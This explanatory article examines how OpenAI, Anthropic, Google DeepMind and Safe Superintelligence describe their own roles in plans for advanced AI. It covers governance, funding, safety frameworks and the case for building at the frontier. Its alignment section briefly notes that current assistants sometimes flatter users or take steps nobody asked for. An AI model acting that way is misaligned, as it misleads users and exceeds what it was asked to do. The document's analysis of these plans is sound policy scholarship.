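# The role that frontier AI companies give themselves in their plans for advanced AI

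## The three companies and the documents in which they set out their plans

A frontier developer, often called a frontier lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the most capable level that exists. The best known include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, which makes Gemini. All three have published accounts of how the world should handle the arrival of AI systems that match or exceed human ability. These accounts, called transition plans, usually cover who should build the systems, how fast, under what safeguards, and what governments should do in the meantime.

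Most frontier systems are large language models. Developers train these models to predict a very large body of text and other data, then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks such as writing software. Training and running the models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which is the largest item in the companies' spending plans. In 2019 several people who later founded Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and compute used to train it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic extrapolated from these laws that AI might equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks within about a decade, though it allowed that progress could slow or halt.

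Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety described a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anthropic tends to avoid the term and prefers "transformative AI" or "powerful AI". AGI would not arrive on the same date under all of these definitions. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a sudden break, but its *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the ablest people in nearly every field.

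Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and not goals of its own. In current systems the failures are often small, as when an assistant flatters its user or takes a step nobody asked for. More capable systems may do work that people cannot check. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Alignment addresses only some of the dangers that the companies describe. OpenAI lists human misuse separately from misaligned AI, because a perfectly obedient system could still help a criminal. It also lists societal disruption, which includes rising inequality and the possibility that authoritarian states use AGI to pull ahead of democracies.

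A company that expects all this and still builds the systems needs to explain why. Anthropic said that 2023 was a good time to set out its strategy because more people had noticed the progress of AI. OpenAI asked for feedback, especially from people who disagree with it. The plans are also relevant to researchers choosing between employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The same essay proposes principles of AI law, for which legislators are the natural audience. Investors became another audience when OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

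### Legal forms, owners and money

OpenAI and Anthropic run their businesses through public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC can earn profits for its stockholders, but its charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose, the interests of the people the company affects, and the stockholders' financial interest. The law largely lets them decide how to balance these, so it matters who chooses the directors.

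OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and deployment. On 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation still controls. Neowin reported in *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* that the Foundation then held a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion, and was entitled to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held roughly 27%, according to a joint statement by the two companies. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. Employees and other investors held the rest. These percentages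 predate the funding rounds of 2026 and are probably lower now.

Those rounds have been very large. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, Sky News Arabia (2026) reports. OpenAI is now looking for more. Six unnamed people familiar with the talks told the *Financial Times* that in September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). By 1 December it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open. In *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026), Nairametrics repeats its 7 November report that OpenAI had secured $11 billion at the lower valuation, which may be a first part of the same round. The $1.25 trillion is best read as an asking price at which investors have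 committed part of the money OpenAI wants.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain than Anthropic's, because Anthropic has had to publish accounts for its share sale. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion and was projected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue multiplies a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue in that year's accounts. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* on the record that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter. The newspaper also put OpenAI's operating loss for its latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, including share-based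 pay.

OpenAI applied in June to list its shares on a stock exchange and planned to do so before the end of 2026, but has since put this off. Its president, Greg Brockman, said publicly in November that it expects to be ready in 2027, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, and the *Financial Times* gives the first half of that year. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company delayed in order to address safety concerns. Investors had also become less keen on AI shares during the autumn. Both may have contributed to the delay, but the public record does not show how much each did.

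Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The most authoritative account of who controls it is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Through a joint company, the seven co-founders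 hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public stockholders share the other 49.9%.

These rules protect the board from outside investors more clearly than they protect the trust from insiders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. That status exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the registration statement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concluded that the founders and the employees, who have their own class of voting stock for certain limited matters, can together overrule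 the trust. He also thinks the trust looks sound as a governance body but much less like an AI safety body. The trust could still choose a board that put safety first, but a determined group of founders and staff could probably bypass it.

Most of Anthropic's large outside owners have no vote. Amazon holds close to 11% of the company and Alphabet, Google's parent, nearly 10%, both in non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). These figures are "fully diluted", meaning they count all the shares that could come into existence. At the offer price, Alphabet's stake in this direct competitor of its own AI division is worth about $149 billion. The co-founders together own about 10%.

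Anthropic was the first frontier developer to list its shares. They were sold at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion, and that it had also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other technology firms. The offer price implied a fully diluted value of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*. By 1 December the market value was about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame.

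Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, Business Today reports from the prospectus. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), citing the amended filing, gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Jagran Josh's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October but names no source. About $72.4 billion of the $80 billion net loss in the first half of the year came from changes in the book value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost the company no cash, according to the breakdown in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Mowshowitz also attributes the loss to the notes, which rose in value because the company had. Business Today blamed most of the loss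 on the cost of computing power, but this looks wrong. The heavier burden is the $895.4 billion of compute that Anthropic has committed to buy, in some cases through 2045, which is more than fifty times its third-quarter revenue.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a listed company that earns most of its income from advertising. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Alphabet funds the division and publishes no separate revenue or valuation for it. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to sell and does not need to attract investors, but its budget depends on Alphabet's executives. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, not a PBC, and no foundation or trust oversees Google DeepMind as one does each of its two rivals.

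### The documents and who speaks in them

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and *How we think about safety and alignment* in 2025, both in the company's name. Altman signed *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). *Built to benefit everyone: our plan* (2026) is a separate document from OpenAI's earlier post *Built to benefit everyone*, which is about the restructuring of October 2025. At Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety* and the Responsible Scaling Policy are company documents, while *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its sequel are essays that Amodei published on his personal website in the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework as a company policy, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a research paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company.

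| Document | Date | Who speaks | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | 2018 | OpenAI | The mission, and a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to assist it |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* | 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Gradual release of more and more capable systems |
| *How we think about safety and alignment* | 2025 | OpenAI | Five safety principles, including learning from released systems |
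| *Built to benefit everyone: our plan* | 2026 | OpenAI | The company's plan for advanced AI and for sharing its benefits |
| *Core views on AI safety* | 2023 | Anthropic | Why Anthropic expects rapid progress and wants to study safety on frontier models |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023, since revised | Anthropic | Safeguards tied to specified dangerous capabilities |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | September 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | A three-step proposal for slowing the growth of capabilities |
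| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | November 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Five principles for legislation, and steps Anthropic has taken towards them |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | 2025 | Rohin Shah and colleagues, researchers | Technical measures against misuse and misalignment |
| Frontier Safety Framework | 2024, since revised | Google DeepMind | Capability levels that call for stronger safeguards |

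A text published in a company's name comes closest to an official position, though it may promise very little. OpenAI called its 2025 statement a "current snapshot" and said it was not certain that all its beliefs were correct. The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Safety Framework are closer to rules because they set out conditions and duties, but each company can revise its own. OpenAI made revision a principle of its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework.

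Amodei's essays are harder to classify. In the November essay, he starts with his early career as a biologist and argues in the first person singular, then switches to "we" to report that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's. It is fair to hold Anthropic to that commitment. His forecasts and views on China are his own, but as chief executive and one of seven people who share the majority of general stockholder votes, he can do a great deal to make them company policy. Altman's public statements raise the same difficulty. Outlook India reported that in his reply to Amodei's September essay, Altman both agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would also take on embedded evaluators.

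The paper by Shah and colleagues does not commit Alphabet to anything. It covers technical methods and is not Google's whole transition plan, since it contains little about how fast Google means to build or how it regards its rivals. What the company's leaders do and say is better evidence on those points. In September, according to Outlook India, they were still stressing acceleration and had not endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

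Anthropic's registration statement is worth reading alongside Amodei's essays, even though nobody wrote it as a plan, because securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements to investors. Mowshowitz found that the statement mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems. Lawyers draft such filings to a standard form, which may explain some of the difference in tone from the essays.

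## What it means for a plan to put its author at the centre

Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". A year earlier, OpenAI had called safety a shared responsibility beyond the reach of any single organisation. A company can believe this and still write a plan in which it does most of the decisive work itself. The steps of a plan show its author's role much better than the tone does.

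A transition plan is lab-centred if it would fail, or lose a main step, without the company that wrote it. A main step is one that the authors need in order to explain how things turn out well. The test is to remove the company from the plan without replacing it and see what no longer happens. Some plans would fail, while others would change only in whose name is on them. The label describes how a plan is built, so a lab-centred plan can still be right and its authors can be sincere.

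### Builder, researcher, judge and example

A company takes the builder's role when its plan requires it to train systems at the frontier. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic justified the same role in 2023 by the needs of safety research, arguing that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added in a footnote that access to such models through an interface was not enough, because researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it need a company that develops the systems in-house.

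A company that takes the researcher's role expects to solve alignment, or a large part of it, itself. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists an "automated AI researcher" first among OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, and they believe OpenAI needs such systems to make sufficient progress on alignment. In this plan OpenAI both builds the models and does the research, because its future research assistants are its own models. A company can build a model without selling it right away, though. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

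A company acting as judge decides when a system is safe enough to release and when work has to stop. The companies set out this role most fully in their safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its Preparedness Framework guides "hard tradeoffs" between building capabilities and reducing risk. If OpenAI judged that the risks of a future model outweighed its benefits, it would look for safeguards, test the model in controlled settings or give it only to trusted users. Anthropic imagined a smaller role for itself if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. It would gather evidence that safety techniques do not work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. This role is closer to an expert witness than a judge, although Anthropic would still decide when to speak up.

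A company acts as an example when its plan relies on others copying it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes it as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, which makes AI companies compete on safety. OpenAI claims a similar success, saying that its Preparedness Framework "helped inspire" the safety commitments that 16 developers signed at an international summit.

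Setting an example does not require being first, and Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits this. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of charges by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says that after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", though he quotes only that phrase. The remark makes sense if it is about research, which may need the most capable models, but it conflicts with Amodei's admission if it is about setting an example.

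### Removal, substitution and overruling

The removal test identifies which step of a plan fails if the author disappears and nobody takes its place. For Anthropic's 2023 document, the answer depends on which of three scenarios holds, defined by how hard alignment proves to be. If alignment is easy, Anthropic wrote, the stakes of anything it does are "much lower", and the transition doesn't need the company. If alignment is hard but solvable, Anthropic's main contribution is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and to spread them. That step fails without Anthropic or a replacement. If alignment is impossible, the world loses a source of warning without Anthropic. The plan is therefore most lab-centred in the intermediate case, which is also where Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference.

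OpenAI's plan of June 2026 needs someone in OpenAI's role for its technical proposals, but not for its political one. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Governments would have to create it, and they could do so even if OpenAI had never existed. But somebody has to build the automated researcher and the "personal AGI" that OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth.

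The substitution test replaces the plan's author with another developer of equal skill and care. Anthropic explained its existence by the need for an institution that could both work with large models and prioritise safety, but other companies could meet that description. Amodei wrote in his September essay that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to "authoritarian powers". At most, this shows that democracies need some careful developer, not that the developer has to be Anthropic.

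Journalists attribute a narrower belief to him. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes Jasmine Sun of *The New York Times*, who thinks Amodei is convinced that human survival depends on his company reaching superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors. That goes further than his essays. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, infers something similar from the company's behaviour. CA23 argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead to do alignment research, and go on to build superintelligence and attempt a "pivotal act", meaning one decisive step that secures the world against dangerous AI. Another careful developer could take Anthropic's place in that plan only if it had the lead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which may be too short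 for the plan to work. Anthropic has not published such a plan, and a company that simply wanted to stay competitive would also race.

The overruling test is about who can make the company do something it does not want to do. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman pointed to a cap on shareholders' returns and to the nonprofit, which could override "any for-profit interests" and cancel obligations to shareholders. The 2025 restructuring ended the cap and left the nonprofit in control. Anthropic has a trust, which founders and staff can probably bypass. Both the nonprofit and the trust are part of the corporate structure they are supposed to restrain.

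An outside authority would be a stronger check, and both companies have asked for one. In June 2026 Amodei proposed binding regulation similar to that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft over its maker's objections, so a true equivalent could overrule Anthropic. OpenAI's proposed international organisation could have a similar effect, depending on its powers. Neither proposal constrains its author until governments act on it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them, but it does not name anyone who would check.

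A plan that would fail without the company but still work with another in its place needs a careful developer, while a plan that would fail in both cases needs this particular company. Either way, if nobody can overrule the company, the plan is only as good as the company's judgement.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter contains the clearest offer by any frontier developer to give up the builder's role. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped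 others to build AGI that benefits everyone.

The clause makes OpenAI replaceable under the substitution test, since another careful developer would do. It does much less to make OpenAI answerable to anyone. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful, close to AGI and ahead, and the Charter gives no outside party a say. A company in a tight race will seldom be sure that a rival is ahead, and it has a strong incentive to doubt the rival's values. It has also become harder to tell when the clause applies, because OpenAI no longer expects AGI to arrive as a sudden break and there may be no clear moment at which anyone is close to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare in August 2026 that some people think AGI already exists.

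In 2023 Altman still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give OpenAI the right incentives. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes a similar OpenAI statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Altman left the clause out of his April 2026 principles. He wrote instead that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and treated them as its new version. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guide its work.

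Altman did not say whether the clause still stands, although he promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. His new wording is weaker in one respect, because it replaces a commitment with an expectation. He now expects the companies, including OpenAI, to solve a problem together and then go on, whereas the Charter had OpenAI leave the race and help the winner. A joint pause may be more useful when several companies are level, since the Charter offers no guidance for a tie, but OpenAI would remain a builder throughout.

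### Google DeepMind's paper and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper from Google DeepMind describes what a developer should do and barely mentions Google. It proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities, restricting access to the models that have them, protecting model files against theft, and using AI to help people supervise other AI. Any frontier developer could adopt these measures, and the programme would lose nothing essential if Google disappeared, so the paper is not lab-centred. It does centre on developers as a class, because the developer runs the tests and largely decides whether the results are good enough. Alphabet's executives could still see a much larger role for the company, which its researchers had no reason to describe.

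Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They intended to sell nothing until they had built it, so that commercial pressure and product deadlines would not distract them. The plan consists entirely of research and building that SSI would do itself. But the founders did not argue that only their team could do this work, so an equally able group with the same protection from the market could replace them. They also did not name an outside body to decide whether the finished system was safe.

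SSI hardly serves as an example to rivals, since a company that releases nothing gives them little to copy. Sutskever later softened this position, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI might release systems earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI in order to understand it. But SSI's original plan was thoroughly lab-centred and had no products or customers, which shows that a company can put itself at the centre of its plan without commercial ambition.

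### Plans that put governments in the company's place

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, published a plan known as Plan A, which centres on an agreement between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's six authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the accompanying scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal.

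Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare how this would work. New AI chips would go to secure data centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure that the operators log and publish all research and training. Companies would still build the models, but more of them would do so in more countries, because publication helps the followers catch up. Scientists everywhere could examine how a model was made and argue over whether the method is safe, so much of the research and judgement would no longer rest with any one company. The plan relies on verification where Amodei's account relies on example. Each government could see what the other was doing, so neither would have to be impressed by the other's conduct.

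Plan A could still work if it lost any one company, but not if it lost either government, so it depends on two states much as a lab-centred plan depends on its lab. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would realistically have to come earlier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, calls for an international halt. Governments would first create an "off switch", the technical and legal means of stopping dangerous AI development, largely through control of specialised chips, and then use it. The plan gives frontier companies no constructive role, since its purpose is to keep them from going further. MIRI's researchers accept that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. Anthropic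 would also favour preventing advanced AI if it became convinced that alignment is impossible, but it wants to collect the evidence by working on frontier models.

A government could also take over development. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found it odd that Plan A omits an American takeover of the companies, for which the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations would provide legal authority. Such a project would probably employ many of the same engineers in the same data centres. Officials would become the judges, and the companies' staff would continue to build and research. The result of the removal test would then depend on what is removed, since abolishing OpenAI as a legal entity might change little but losing its staff would cripple the project. If a company proposed a state project with itself as the main contractor, its plan would still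 be lab-centred in the builder's and researcher's roles. The overruling problem would apply to the state instead. Kokotajlo calls several frontier companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because nationalisation could leave one man in control of them all.

### Capture, show and ordinary duties

A plan is lab-centred if it cannot work without the company that wrote it. Regulatory capture is different. It occurs when companies bend the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage, and the evidence for it is who gains from a rule. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of capture. A company can capture a regulator without having any plan for advanced AI, and SSI could write a lab-centred plan without approaching a regulator.

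Critics also accuse companies of making safety claims for show. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported the charge that OpenAI's policy ideas are a cover for "regulatory nihilism". But sincerity does not make a plan less lab-centred, and may make it more so, because someone who believes that only his company deserves trust will probably give it a larger role than a cynic who wants good publicity.

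A company can write about its own duties without putting itself at the centre of its plan. A developer that promises to test its models and report accidents is describing what it owes to others, as a car maker does in a recall policy. If the company disappeared, its models would too, and the duty would no longer be needed. A role is different because it involves helping to deal with danger from others. If the company disappeared, that danger would remain, and the plan would have lost one of its means of dealing with it. Much of the text of the safety frameworks concerns duties rather than roles.

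The published texts fill the four roles unevenly, and Google DeepMind's row is the thinnest.

| Company | Builder | Researcher | Judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes. It "must be on the cutting edge", though the Charter promises to yield to a careful rival that is ahead | Yes. It expects to need its own AI systems to make enough progress on alignment | Yes, under its Preparedness Framework. It also proposes an international body that could help slow development | In part. It says its framework "helped inspire" commitments by 16 developers |
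| Anthropic | Yes. It holds that serious safety research requires developing large models in-house | Yes, above all if alignment is hard but solvable | Yes, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing | Yes. The "race to the top" depends on it |
| Google DeepMind | Not claimed. Shah and colleagues write for any developer | Shared. Other developers could use the same methods | Yes, for its own models, under its Frontier Safety Framework | Not claimed in the paper |
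| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Yes. Superintelligence was to be its only product | Yes. Safety and capability work happen in the same company | Yes, by default. The founders named no outside judge | No. It planned to release nothing for others to copy |

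## The argument that a careful company must build at the frontier

A company that fears advanced AI but builds it anyway needs an argument for doing so. Anthropic has published the fullest one, spread across several documents. It can be arranged as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Very capable AI is coming, whoever builds it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".
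2. Useful safety research needs the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems".
3. These models cost so much that the company must succeed commercially. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, it calls commercial success "central to our mission" because the money allows research on frontier models.
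4. A careful company at the frontier lowers risk by more than its presence speeds up the race. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's founders believed they could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which the company did not exist.

The argument's conclusion is that a careful company should build at the frontier. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" and says in its constitution that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

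If nobody else were going to build powerful AI, a worried company could avoid the danger by not building it either. If outsiders could do the safety research just as well, the company would have to lower risk in some other way, such as by influencing its rivals. The need for money also makes the last premise harder to defend, because a company that must sell its models gives its competitors a reason to sell better ones.

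### OpenAI's earlier version

OpenAI used much of this argument before Anthropic existed. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to develop AGI alone. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei, then a research leader there, reasoned similarly in 2019, just after the company warned that people might misuse its language model GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Altman agreed. The lead over other developers was supposed to give OpenAI time to make the models safe.

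The plan depended on OpenAI holding back its next model, GPT-3, but the company did not hold it back for long. In June 2020 it opened access to the model through a programming interface. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI soon afterwards.

OpenAI's founders meant it to be the careful alternative to Google, and Anthropic later became that alternative to OpenAI. Both founding teams could accept all four of the argument's premises, and each added a competitor to the race. The argument includes no criterion for when the frontier has enough careful companies.

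Altman gave a different reason for speed in his 2023 essay on planning for AGI. He thought it would be safest to reach AGI soon and then progress gradually, partly because this would leave less of a "compute overhang". An overhang builds up when chips keep improving while AI research stands still, so that whoever resumes the research can make a sudden large jump. If Altman is right, building sooner reduces risk and the fourth premise becomes much easier to defend. But developers who use more compute also encourage chip makers to produce more. Altman later looked for investors to expand chip production, which would make a larger jump possible.

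### Whether powerful AI would come anyway

Anthropic's evidence in 2023 was mostly about compute. It estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected another thousandfold increase within five years. Based on these trends, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It said its staff tended to think the larger picture was more likely than not to be right, but acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

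Such trends show what more compute would achieve if somebody paid for it, and in 2026 it is fairly clear that others would pay if one company stopped. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), came close to American frontier performance in July. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed, the others would probably reach the same capabilities only slightly later.

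The premise was much weaker when OpenAI began scaling language models. Hao reports that Google's leaders turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool the company's compute for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. She also reports that Chinese companies and investors showed little enthusiasm for funding very large models until then. It is unclear from her history how long other companies would have waited if OpenAI had not gone first. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and compute was getting cheaper, so another company would probably have scaled language models eventually. Still, a few more years might have helped safety research.

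Amodei made a related concession when he defended Anthropic on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023. He said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction to it might matter ten times more than anything else. By his own account, one company's release had changed how fast another was moving. Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3, so they helped create the race they now treat as fixed.

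The companies' present conduct has a similar effect. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The newsletter also reports that the research organisation GovAI largely agreed that the collective-action problem was real. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's registration statement that the company will not slow down much unless the whole industry does. Rivals can point to Anthropic as their own reason not to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in September while the major companies went on investing heavily, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

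Each company may therefore be right that AI is coming with or without it, while the companies together are the main reason it is coming so quickly. This is a good reason not to expect much from one company's withdrawal, but a poor argument against a joint agreement or a law, which would change what everyone expects of the others. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei's January essay affirmed a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless, and ruled out most attempts to do anything about it. Amodei's position has since shifted somewhat. By November he was asking Congress to limit how fast companies may automate AI research, which is consistent with taking the collective problem seriously.

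But Amodei also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, Anthropic can say that it builds because others will, but if a pause is also undesirable, Anthropic has a reason to build even if others would stop. Amodei gives two such reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a more manageable transition that took centuries. The two statements are compatible, since a slow transition is not a halt, but they don't make clear how reluctant Anthropic is to build.

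### Whether safety research needs a company's own models

In its 2023 document Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. It argued that some safety problems may arise only near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Examples of such methods are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge them. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, because their concern is with future models. Finally, it argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence.

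This is a case for building because, according to Anthropic's footnote, access through an interface is not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Interpretability means working out what a model computes by examining its internal parts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.

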